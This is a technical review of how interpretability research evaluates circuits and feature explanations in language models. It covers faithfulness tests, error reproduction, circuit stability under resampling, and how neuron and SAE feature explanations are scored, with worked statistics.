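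Passing is also weaker evidence than failing when the evaluation set is small. A circuit passes the equivalence test unless the test detects a difference, which it rarely can with only a few prompts. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 75% of all prompts, well outside the permitted range. A simple binomial test at the 5% level would still pass it about 77% of the time with 20 prompts, but less than 1% of the time with 200. The independence test has the same weakness, and Shi and colleagues note that they did not measure how often either test misses a real fault.

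Using more prompts would not fix another limit of the equivalence test. A circuit that scores far above the model on half of the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass, because the test counts only which of the two scores higher on each prompt.

### Prompts the model gets wrong

IOI evaluation sets contain few prompts on which GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found 884 such errors in 100,000 prompts. At that rate, a random set of 100 prompts has a 41% chance of containing no errors. A program that always gave the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts but explain none of the model's mistakes.

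They therefore measured agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. A_ok is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit reproduces, and A_err is the share of the model's errors for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. They kept all 884 errors and sampled 10,000 of the prompts that the model gets right.

They tested the manual circuit from 2022 and circuits from three automatic methods. ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues, removes connections one at a time when doing so barely changes the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off. Their faithfulness measure subtracts the score of an empty circuit.

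| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness (mean ablation) | A_ok (mean ablation) | A_err (mean ablation) | A_err (resampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

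Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, all four circuits reproduce fewer than half, because they usually give the correct name when the model doesn't. The automatic methods searched for circuits that matched the model's full output distribution, whether or not its answer was correct, but the model made errors on only about 1% of the prompts used in the search.

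Under resampling, which replaces activations with those from a single other prompt, the circuits reproduce more errors. However, the manual circuit's A_ok falls to 91.2% and its faithfulness to 0.644.

The rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation, because the small model in the docstring task is wrong on 35% of prompts. Under mean ablation, the manual docstring circuit reproduces 77.1% of the model's correct answers but only 35.8% of its errors. Under resampling, this gap shrinks from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mostly because the circuit gets worse at reproducing correct answers. An EAP-IG circuit for the same task reproduces 65.6% of correct answers and 69.4% of errors, so the gap is not inevitable.

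Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the MIB benchmark, where they tested six combinations of model and task. In one, Gemma-2 answers multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. Of the questions used for the circuit search, it gets 38.4% wrong. On test questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2's connections reproduces 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors.

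### Are errors just close calls?

When a model chooses the wrong name, its margin tends to be small. If it prefers that name by only 0.2 logits, even a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. Correct answers usually have larger margins, so they are easier to reproduce. To check whether this explains the gap, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's.

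On several benchmark tasks, the closeness of the model's decisions explains much or all of the gap between how often a circuit reproduces correct answers and how often it reproduces errors. For Llama-3.1 on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduces 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers that were matched to the errors for closeness. The circuit is unreliable on close decisions, whether right or wrong, and the high overall figure comes from easy questions. For Gemma-2 on the easier ARC questions, however, gaps of 15 to 21 points remain after matching at three circuit sizes.

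On IOI, a large gap remains for every circuit. The researchers could match 805 of the 884 errors. On the matched prompts, the manual circuit still reproduces 94.9% of correct answers but only 14.8% of errors under mean ablation. For EAP-IG, the gap falls from 57.4 to 39.5 points. Close calls alone can't explain these circuits' bias towards the correct name.

Including more errors in the search helps only partly. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, average A_err rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but A_ok fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A search on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave an A_err of 44.2% and an A_ok of 91.4%. Computing the replacement activations from errors also improved A_err, but just adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name recovered at least as many errors. A circuit can therefore reproduce more errors just by becoming more likely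 to give wrong answers, without containing anything that explains them.

Researchers can find errors with fewer prompts by writing ones that cause them. Wang and colleagues did this in 2022 by adding a sentence that repeats the correct name, such as a remark about Mary's good day between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the length of the prompt was not the cause. At 23.4%, about 430 prompts would yield 100 errors, compared with about 11,300 ordinary ones. But these errors may have different causes from those on ordinary prompts, so a circuit could reproduce one kind and miss the other.

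### Restoring the missing heads

If the manual circuit fails to reproduce errors because it lacks parts of the model, adding those parts should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues considered 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at one position in the sentence. Their search rewarded additions that reproduced errors, with a penalty for losing more than half a point in A_ok and a small penalty for each addition. They ran it on about 42,600 prompts with 463 errors and used a further 17,400 prompts to choose among the results. The final version has 63 additions.

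They then tested it on 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors:

| Version | A_err | A_ok |
|---|---|---|
| Manual circuit | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| With 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |
| With random additions of similar structure | 17.3–41.3% | not compared here |
| Manual circuit with a constant bias to the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.93% |

The last two rows rule out simple explanations. Adding heads at random helps much less, and so does a general bias towards the wrong name that eliminates the same number of correct answers.

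The expanded circuit matched the model on 137 more of its errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. This raised agreement over all 26,000 prompts by only 0.12 points, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would have seen almost no reason to prefer the expanded circuit. The model made 225 errors, which gives a 95% Wilson interval for the new A_err of about 69% to 80%, before allowing for shared templates. On 5,200 fresh prompts, A_ok fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit the researchers had set. All of these prompts come from the IOI generator, so the repair may not carry over to other kinds of sentences.

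Some of the errors depend on the object in the sentence. In one example, the model wrongly says that Courtney gave a bone to Courtney. When the researchers gave the added heads the information they would have read from "snack" instead of the actual object, and changed nothing else, the circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 recovered errors. For 68 of those, the switch disappeared when the researchers held fixed the heads that normally steer attention away from the repeated name. The object therefore seems to affect how well the model suppresses that name. The object has no such role in the 2022 account, although the romantic objects in the adversarial tests also suggest that it matters. Researchers are unlikely to notice this effect if their test set has few errors and few objects.

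### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

The scoring rule is another problem, even when a set has many errors and many objects. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, asked whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. They scored faithfulness as the negative KL divergence from the model on 100 validation prompts. On 100 separate test prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for greater-than, how often it gave a valid year. For both measurements, they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the test prompts.

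Four search methods were run 30 times each on IOI, greater-than, docstring and an acronym-completion task. The share of misranked pairs was 13.2% for Edge-SP, a method that learns which connections to keep, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Search methods use scores like this one to choose between circuits, so a better search would not necessarily find a better circuit.

Most of these mistakes were small. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with three different replacement prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is a difference of two runs in 300. A new set of test prompts would probably reverse many such small differences. The two measures can also legitimately disagree, because a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer while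 a larger change can leave another answer the same.

The larger losses need another explanation, and Geng and colleagues propose one they call context distortion. A circuit normally receives signals from the rest of the model. Ablation replaces those signals, so the circuit runs on inputs it would not receive in the intact model. One circuit may perform better on these inputs than another even though it reproduces the model less well.

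To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point (3.36 points on average). In every pair, faithfulness had ranked the worse circuit higher on both the validation and test prompts. They then restored some of the original signals outside the circuits without changing the circuits. In 96 of the 100 pairs, faithfulness now ranked the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

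This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the wrong choice in these pairs. It doesn't show that distortion causes 96% of all misrankings, because the researchers chose persistent cases and tried up to 50 sets of signals for each. The same search might also reverse some correct rankings.

More prompts cannot correct a preference that comes from the scoring rule. Suppose that over the whole population, faithfulness favours the worse circuit by an average of d, and that the difference between the two scores has standard deviation s from prompt to prompt. Since the standard error is s / √n, the probability of choosing the worse circuit with n independent prompts is roughly

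Φ(d√n / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is 0.02 and s is 0.2, this probability is 69% with 25 prompts, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. A larger evaluation set makes the wrong choice more certain.

Changing the faithfulness formula doesn't help much either. On the four language-model tasks, the KL score misranked 18.0% of pairs overall, compared with 16.4% for a score based on logit differences and 17.6% for one based on probability differences.

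The choice of ablation makes a bigger difference, but no single choice is best on every task. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped some parts of published circuits for others and compared each altered circuit with the original. On IOI, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of these pairs when ablated activations were replaced with activations from other prompts, 33.9% when they were replaced with averages, and 3.9% when they were replaced with zeros. On greater-than, the corresponding figures were 1.7%, 1.7% and 55.6%.

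Geng and colleagues do not propose restoring signals as a new way to score circuits, since the restored signals could supply information that a circuit can't compute for itself. They leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting the signals it receives.

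## Circuits that change when the prompts are resampled

Researchers use prompts to find circuits as well as to score them, so a new set of prompts can produce a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation. On this view, a published circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts, and researchers should report how much it would change with another.

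### From noisy scores to a different circuit

Many automatic circuit searches score each connection's effect on the output for each prompt, average the scores over all the prompts, and keep the connections whose average is further from zero than a cutoff. The average has a standard error, and if the average is close to the cutoff, even a tiny error can change whether the connection is kept.

Suppose a search keeps every connection whose average score exceeds 0.10, and four connections have true averages of 0.50, 0.30, 0.11 and 0.09. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 0.02. The two strongest connections are at least ten standard errors above the cutoff, so every search keeps them. The connection at 0.11 is kept 69% of the time and the one at 0.09 is kept 31% of the time. If the errors for these two connections are independent,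 two searches on separate sets of 100 prompts return the same circuit only 33% of the time. With 400 prompts each, they agree 54% of the time. A real model has thousands of connections, and many may lie close to the cutoff.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits A and B as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

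If one search keeps connections 1, 2 and 3 and another keeps 1, 2 and 4, the circuits share two of the four connections found in either, so the index is 0.5, although two thirds of each circuit is the same. Circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. The index is coarse for small circuits, since two circuits with three connections each can only score 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.

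### How much circuits changed in GPT-2 and Llama

Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap for EAP-IG, the gradient-based search, in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, and subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose the verb form that matches a subject such as "The worker" or "The workers". They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap resamples of a dataset, on newly generated datasets of the same kind, and on paraphrased prompts. Each search began with the 30 highest-scoring connections and added more until the selection contained a path from input to output.

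| Average overlap between circuits | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
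| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The average for new datasets is just below 0.8, the threshold that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose for reporting. However, the three averages cover different tasks, and over the five rows with all three measurements they are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. GPT-2's perfect score on agreement means little because that circuit consists of a single connection.

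Some of the least stable circuits also matched the full model poorly. Under the bootstrap, the IOI circuits in the two Llama models gave a different answer from the full model on 66% and 69% of prompts, compared with 11% in GPT-2. The circuits were also often tiny. Seven versions of the method found IOI circuits of 3 to 12 connections in Llama Instruct, and replacing one or two connections in a circuit that small greatly reduces the overlap. The low overlap figures may therefore overstate how unstable a larger and more faithful circuit would be.

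Much of the noise comes from the approximation that makes the search fast. Méloux and colleagues compared EAP, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, with exact ablation of each connection in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the coefficient of variation of a connection's score (the standard deviation divided by the average) was about 0.5 for exact ablation and above 1 for EAP. EAP's ratio is higher because it underestimates the average effect even more than it underestimates the spread.

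The difference matters most near the cutoff. If a connection's true score is 10% above the cutoff, that gap equals two standard errors with about 120 independent prompts when the coefficient of variation is 0.5, and with about 480 when it is 1.

### Why new datasets gave steadier circuits

Surprisingly, new datasets changed the circuits less than resampling an old one did. The bootstrap is useful because it imitates drawing new data, so it shouldn't produce more variation than new datasets do, even though each resample repeats some prompts and contains on average only about 63% of the originals. If s is the standard deviation of a connection's scores, the difference between its averages on two new datasets of n prompts from the same population has a variance of 2s²/n, and the variance for two bootstrap resamples of n prompts is about the same.

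Méloux and colleagues take the result to show that the search is consistent when the distribution of prompts is stable, but sensitive to the particular sample. That doesn't explain the gap, since new datasets are also different samples. More likely, the bootstrap and new-dataset conditions differed in other ways. For IOI and greater-than, the researchers used both published datasets and prompt generators, and the prompts from the two sources may not have been equivalent. On IOI, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap but only 15% on new datasets, a difference that resampling alone should not produce. On the agreement task, where a generator supplied the prompts, the gap in overlap is much smaller.

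The mix of templates could also contribute, because a bootstrap resample changes the mix at random, while a generator that fills every template equally often gives each new dataset the same mix. Whatever the cause, 0.561 is a poor estimate of how well a circuit would match one found on a newly generated set. The 0.790 figure measures that directly, but only for prompts from the same generator.

### Noise within a template and differences between templates

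In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate ordinary sampling noise from differences between templates. They reduce the sampling noise by changing how the search scores connections. EAP-IG moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. It averages the gradient (the output's sensitivity to an activation) over these steps, then multiplies the average by the activation's total change. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step.

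Suppose an activation rises by 9 in one step, where the gradient is 1, and then by 1 in the next step, where the gradient is 5. CEAP scores it 9 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 14. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 10 by the average gradient of 3 and gets 30, because it gives the short, steep step too much weight. Wu and colleagues ran both methods on four sets of 1,000 prompts for each template, and CEAP's circuits overlapped across the sets at least as much as EAP-IG's.

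Templates still differed under better scoring. When the researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. Most searches average over such groups. If a connection scores 0.30 on one group and 0 on the other, a cutoff of 0.10 keeps it only if the first group makes up more than a third of the prompts. A larger set with the same mix makes that decision more stable, but it still depends on the mix.

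Wu and colleagues conclude that a single circuit for a whole task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in countless templates. In one case, they took a circuit found on one prompt and patched it on another to make plural verbs more likely, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. This case illustrates a practical risk, though it can't show how common such failures are. Circuits with different connections might still carry out the same algorithm, which researchers can test by running each circuit on the inputs that produced the other.

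### Different connections, same behaviour

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* resampled prompts to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models, a family of open language models. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. In each condition, the words came from one of four bands, grouped by how often they occur in the training data, or from a control mix. The researchers ran the ACDC search on three independently generated prompt sets per condition, all with the same format and copying rule.

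| Model size (parameters) | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy on its own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency slightly but detectably changed which connections the search kept, but repeating the search within one frequency band changed them much more. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet circuits found on one set of prompts had 99.0% to 101.7% of their original accuracy on another set from that band.

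Transfer between bands was sometimes less complete. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. In a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better from more common words to rarer ones.

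The researchers attribute the varying structure to redundancy. Suppose either of two connections can carry the same signal. When ACDC removes one, the output hardly changes because the other still works, but removing both would damage it. A small difference between sets of prompts can move the measured effect of one connection across the threshold, changing which of the two ACDC keeps.

More prompts might make the search select the same connection every time, but the circuit would still not be unique, because the other connection would also work. A stable result may only mean that the search consistently selects one of several workable circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues found two IOI circuits by penalising reuse, and both perform the task although their overlap is only 0.04.

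Successful transfer would be weak evidence if the test could not detect different mechanisms. To check, the researchers trained small models to copy a token from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are as distinct as copying and memory. It could still miss small differences, or specialisation at particular token positions, because the circuits did not distinguish between positions.

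### What a claim about function can keep

The Pythia circuits partly overlapped. Removing any one of the 75 from its model reduced accuracy on the task to at most 0.44%, so each contained something essential. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The best-known copying mechanism uses induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed. In the largest model, all 25 heads with this attention pattern were in the core shared by all five conditions.

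These results support a claim such as "the model copies by matching the repeated words and reproducing what came next". They don't support calling one set of about 2,300 connections in the largest model "the" copying circuit, or concluding that a connection is unimportant because one search left it out. Comparisons between models need the same caution. If researchers extract one circuit before further training and one after, the differences between the two circuits may be no larger than those between two searches on the same model.

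The result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* covers changes in word frequency within a fixed format. It doesn't establish that Wu and colleagues' two groups of templates use the same mechanism, because the paper didn't vary sentence templates as they did. The two groups could reflect two algorithms or two routes through a redundant network.

Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, as most studies do, can also hide the difference between a complete circuit and an incomplete one. The researchers tried this on the core of connections common to all five conditions. Accuracy was 22 points higher in the smallest model than when they kept only the core's own connections, and 85 points higher in the largest, rising from about 12% to 97%. The 85-point gain is an extreme case because the core is deliberately incomplete. The full circuits in that model already scored 88% with only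 their own connections kept, so they could have gained at most 12 points. Both tests use the same prompts, so enlarging the evaluation set would not correct the inflation.

### Stability as a sign of generalisation

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* proposes that a model is more likely to generalise if it uses a consistent circuit across the parts of a task. To avoid the cutoff problem, the paper keeps a score for every connection and compares two circuits by the correlation between their rankings. Noise can still affect this measure because it also ranks thousands of connections that have almost no effect.

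One experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2b divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand. With a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for similarity, the circuits for these types formed about five families. Circuits for problems with a longer first number mostly belonged to a different family from circuits for problems with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. When adding a six-digit number and a two-digit number, the model also solved 70% of problems if the six-digit number came first, but only 47% if the two-digit number did.

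A further experiment tested phi-1.5 on evaluating logical expressions. In expressions that use only "not", extra parentheses never change the answer, but the model used different circuits with and without them, and adding them reduced its accuracy by 40%. Once "and" is allowed, parentheses can change the answer. The circuits differed here too, but accuracy varied less, and the paper treats these differences as appropriate. A stable circuit is therefore a good sign only if researchers know in advance which inputs the model should handle alike.

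These experiments show that unstable circuits and uneven accuracy can occur together, but they don't show that instability causes failure. A model that is guessing may produce noisier scores, which would make its circuits look unstable. The evidence is also limited to three case studies of one or two models each. In the third, prompting two models to reason step by step improved accuracy and circuit stability on questions about sport. But the paper split those questions at random, so the result measures variation between samples more than consistency across different kinds of question.

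Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build stability into the search. They delete each example with probability p, run an existing search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. The final circuit includes only components that the search selects in more than a share τ of runs, after allowing for sampling error. With 99.9% confidence, a component's place in the circuit then remains unchanged if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

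r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

examples. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Raising r to 59 at the same τ means deleting 99% of the examples in each run. The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to a dataset, which is much less than a new sample or a new set of templates.

In GPT-2 small, the stable circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer connections on IOI, 38% fewer on a harder version of IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than. On prompts from a shifted distribution, the stable circuits were 91% accurate on the harder IOI task, compared with 85% for the ordinary ones, and at least as accurate on the other two tasks. Anani and colleagues chose p and τ separately for each language task and reported the best configuration, so selection may explain some of the advantage.

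Their largest gains, in image classifiers, are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the stable circuits averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 7% for the full model. Each circuit was for one class, such as crocodiles, and the researchers tested it only on images of that class. A circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile test. A circuit with high accuracy here may still be a useful detector for its class, but if it succeeds where the model almost always fails, it isn't reproducing what the model does.

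## Explanations of features tested on their strongest examples

Researchers usually work out what a feature means from the texts on which it is most active, and then test the explanation largely on texts of the same kind. These tests may not show what else the feature responds to, just as photographs of crocodiles alone cannot show whether a supposed crocodile detector also responds to lizards.

### Where the choice of texts enters

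Bills and colleagues set the pattern in 2023, when they had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through the model and record how active each neuron is on each token.
2. Find the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations and show them to GPT-4, which writes a short description.
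3. Have a simulator, another instance of GPT-4, predict the activations on unseen excerpts from the description.
4. Correlate the predicted and the real activations to get the score.

Every step except the last involves choosing texts. A feature that responds to computer code, for example, will look inactive in a corpus of novels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model with an SAE of 131,000 features, and on average 15% of the features in each layer were never active. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

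Researchers usually score an explanation on a mix of random excerpts and those on which the feature is most active. Paulo and colleagues explain that this biases the score but reduces noise when researchers can use only a few excerpts. Simulating a feature one token at a time on 100 excerpts takes about 500,000 input tokens.

Researchers also choose which neurons to report. Lee and colleagues compared the original instructions for GPT-4 with four simpler versions. The original did best on neurons with published scores above 0.35, but not on randomly chosen neurons. The published scores came from the original instructions, so selecting neurons by those scores favoured the original instructions.

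### Ten texts and an over-broad description

More than 1,000 of the GPT-2 explanations scored at least 0.8. Bills and colleagues took such scores to mean that the explanations account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", but warned that even high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a stricter test to 300 of these explanations, chosen at random.

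They treated each explanation as a yes-or-no prediction. Let D be the test texts that fit the description and A the test texts on which the neuron is active. Then

precision = |D ∩ A| / |D|

recall = |D ∩ A| / |A|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is low if the description is too broad, and recall is low if it is too narrow. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. If the description fits 8 texts, the neuron is active on 10, and 4 texts are in both groups, then precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44.

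To measure precision, Huang and colleagues had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had the language model judge whether it fitted the description. On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 only 0.56. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

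The original scores had missed such errors because each came from only ten texts, five top-activating and five random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The top five texts all contain "2000", so the description predicts them correctly. Only a random text that contains "2001" can expose the error. If a share q of the corpus contains it, the chance that at least one of n random texts does is

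1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1%, a sample of five random texts has a 0.5% chance of revealing the error. A 95% chance requires ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000 texts. Sampling only from texts that fit the description requires far fewer. If half of those texts contain "2001", a sample of five has a 97% chance of revealing the error.

The F1 of 0.56 is compatible with the scores of 0.8 because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas the original claim concerned strong activations. Their precision also gives a rare phrase on the list as much weight as a common one, so it doesn't measure how often a user would see errors in ordinary text. They found almost no correlation between the old scores and F1 (−0.1), but all 300 old scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow would hide most relationships.

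Texts written by a language model can miss cases too. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives the example of a model that receives the description "stop" and writes test sentences with "don't stop" but none with "won't stop".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their descriptions suggest. In a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found little or no sign of such effects, which no choice of texts for steps 1 to 3 would have revealed.

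### A meaning that changes with the corpus

A description that fits all of a neuron's strongest examples may still reflect the corpus they came from as much as the neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the same BERT neurons with sentences from several sources. Neuron 221 seemed to represent one thing in Quora questions, another in Wikipedia and another in books. The researchers found an average of about 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Linear combinations of neurons, the kind of direction an SAE looks for, produced the same illusion.

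Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. If sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to come from one cluster and share a topic. The other cause is that each corpus covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so the cluster at the far end changes with the corpus. Held-out sentences from the same corpus would probably confirm the wrong meaning. The researchers therefore recommend looking at several datasets.

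The choice of corpus doesn't always matter this much. When Paulo and colleagues wrote explanations from two large, mixed collections of text, the median scores on one test were 0.74 and 0.76. But both collections were broad, and scores for individual features can differ a lot even when the medians are similar.

### Sampling weaker activations

Paulo and colleagues also used more than 500 SAE features to test different ways of choosing the activating texts given to the explaining model. The model received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, drawn from the strongest activations, at random from all activations, or evenly from ten bands of activation strength.

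They scored the results with two tests that take much less compute than simulation. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model classifies whether they fit the description. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both tests. Each feature had 100 non-activating excerpts and 100 activating ones, ten from each band.

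| Excerpts used to write the explanation | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random activations | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Evenly from ten bands | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The medians differ little, but the types of error differ. Explanations written from the strongest examples were more specific and better at rejecting non-activating texts, but their accuracy fell faster on weaker activations. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Random examples showed that the feature also responds to "buff" and to the television character Buffy, and the broader description raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

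For a feature about food and leftovers, the explanation written from the strongest examples scored 0.89 on detection. The explanation written from random examples was a vague one about prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.54. So sampling weaker activations does not always produce a better explanation. The case for including them in the test is stronger, because a test on top examples alone could not have shown what the buffer description left out.

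Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a non-activating text chosen at random is usually unrelated to the feature, and even a vague description is enough to rule it out. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder non-activating examples from texts that activate similar features. These would show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain context.

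Recent work still relies heavily on the older choices. *NeuronScope* (2026) builds its first explanations from high-activation texts, though it then splits them up to handle neurons with several meanings. *DECODE* (2026) uses 20 activating examples per feature from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their explanations. Because such examples can't test whether a description is specific, it adds scores that use random non-activating texts, but these are the negatives that vague descriptions pass most easily.

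### Scoring well without the explanation

The way software prepares the excerpts can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured how well simple rules could score if they ignored both the explanation and the words of the text. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of a GPT-2 SAE.

In an activating excerpt, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum. A non-activating excerpt has no active tokens, so the software marks other tokens, using the average number of active tokens in the activating excerpts, rounded up. That average includes tokens below the 30% threshold, which are not marked in activating excerpts, so non-activating excerpts have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones only 1.9.

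A rule that counts marks and is given the fixed number had an average accuracy of 96.9% across the two kinds of excerpt, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had the explanations. On 500 further features, a version of the rule that infers the number from the unlabelled marks reached 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for the language models. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with a version of the same software, which also reproduced the stored order of the excerpts.

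Simulation scores have a similar weakness. Neuronpedia cuts activating excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the strongest activation is on the ninth token 91% of the time. Ignoring the explanation and predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. On about 50 of these features, two simulators that used the explanations scored 0.48 and 0.39.

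OpenAI's sets of top and random excerpts contain another cue. Chen splits the correlation between real and predicted activations into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' real and predicted average activations, and r_w is the correlation between the real and predicted deviations from those averages. If a predictor assigns each excerpt's true average to every token in it, r_b and η̂ are both 1, the term containing r_w is zero, and the score is η.

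Across 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, η averaged 0.288 and GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. Predicting 1 for every token in the top five excerpts and 0 for all other tokens scored 0.227. GPT-4 didn't know which excerpts were the top five, but it could have averaged 0.160 just by recognising the right kind of excerpt, without predicting which tokens in it activate the neuron.

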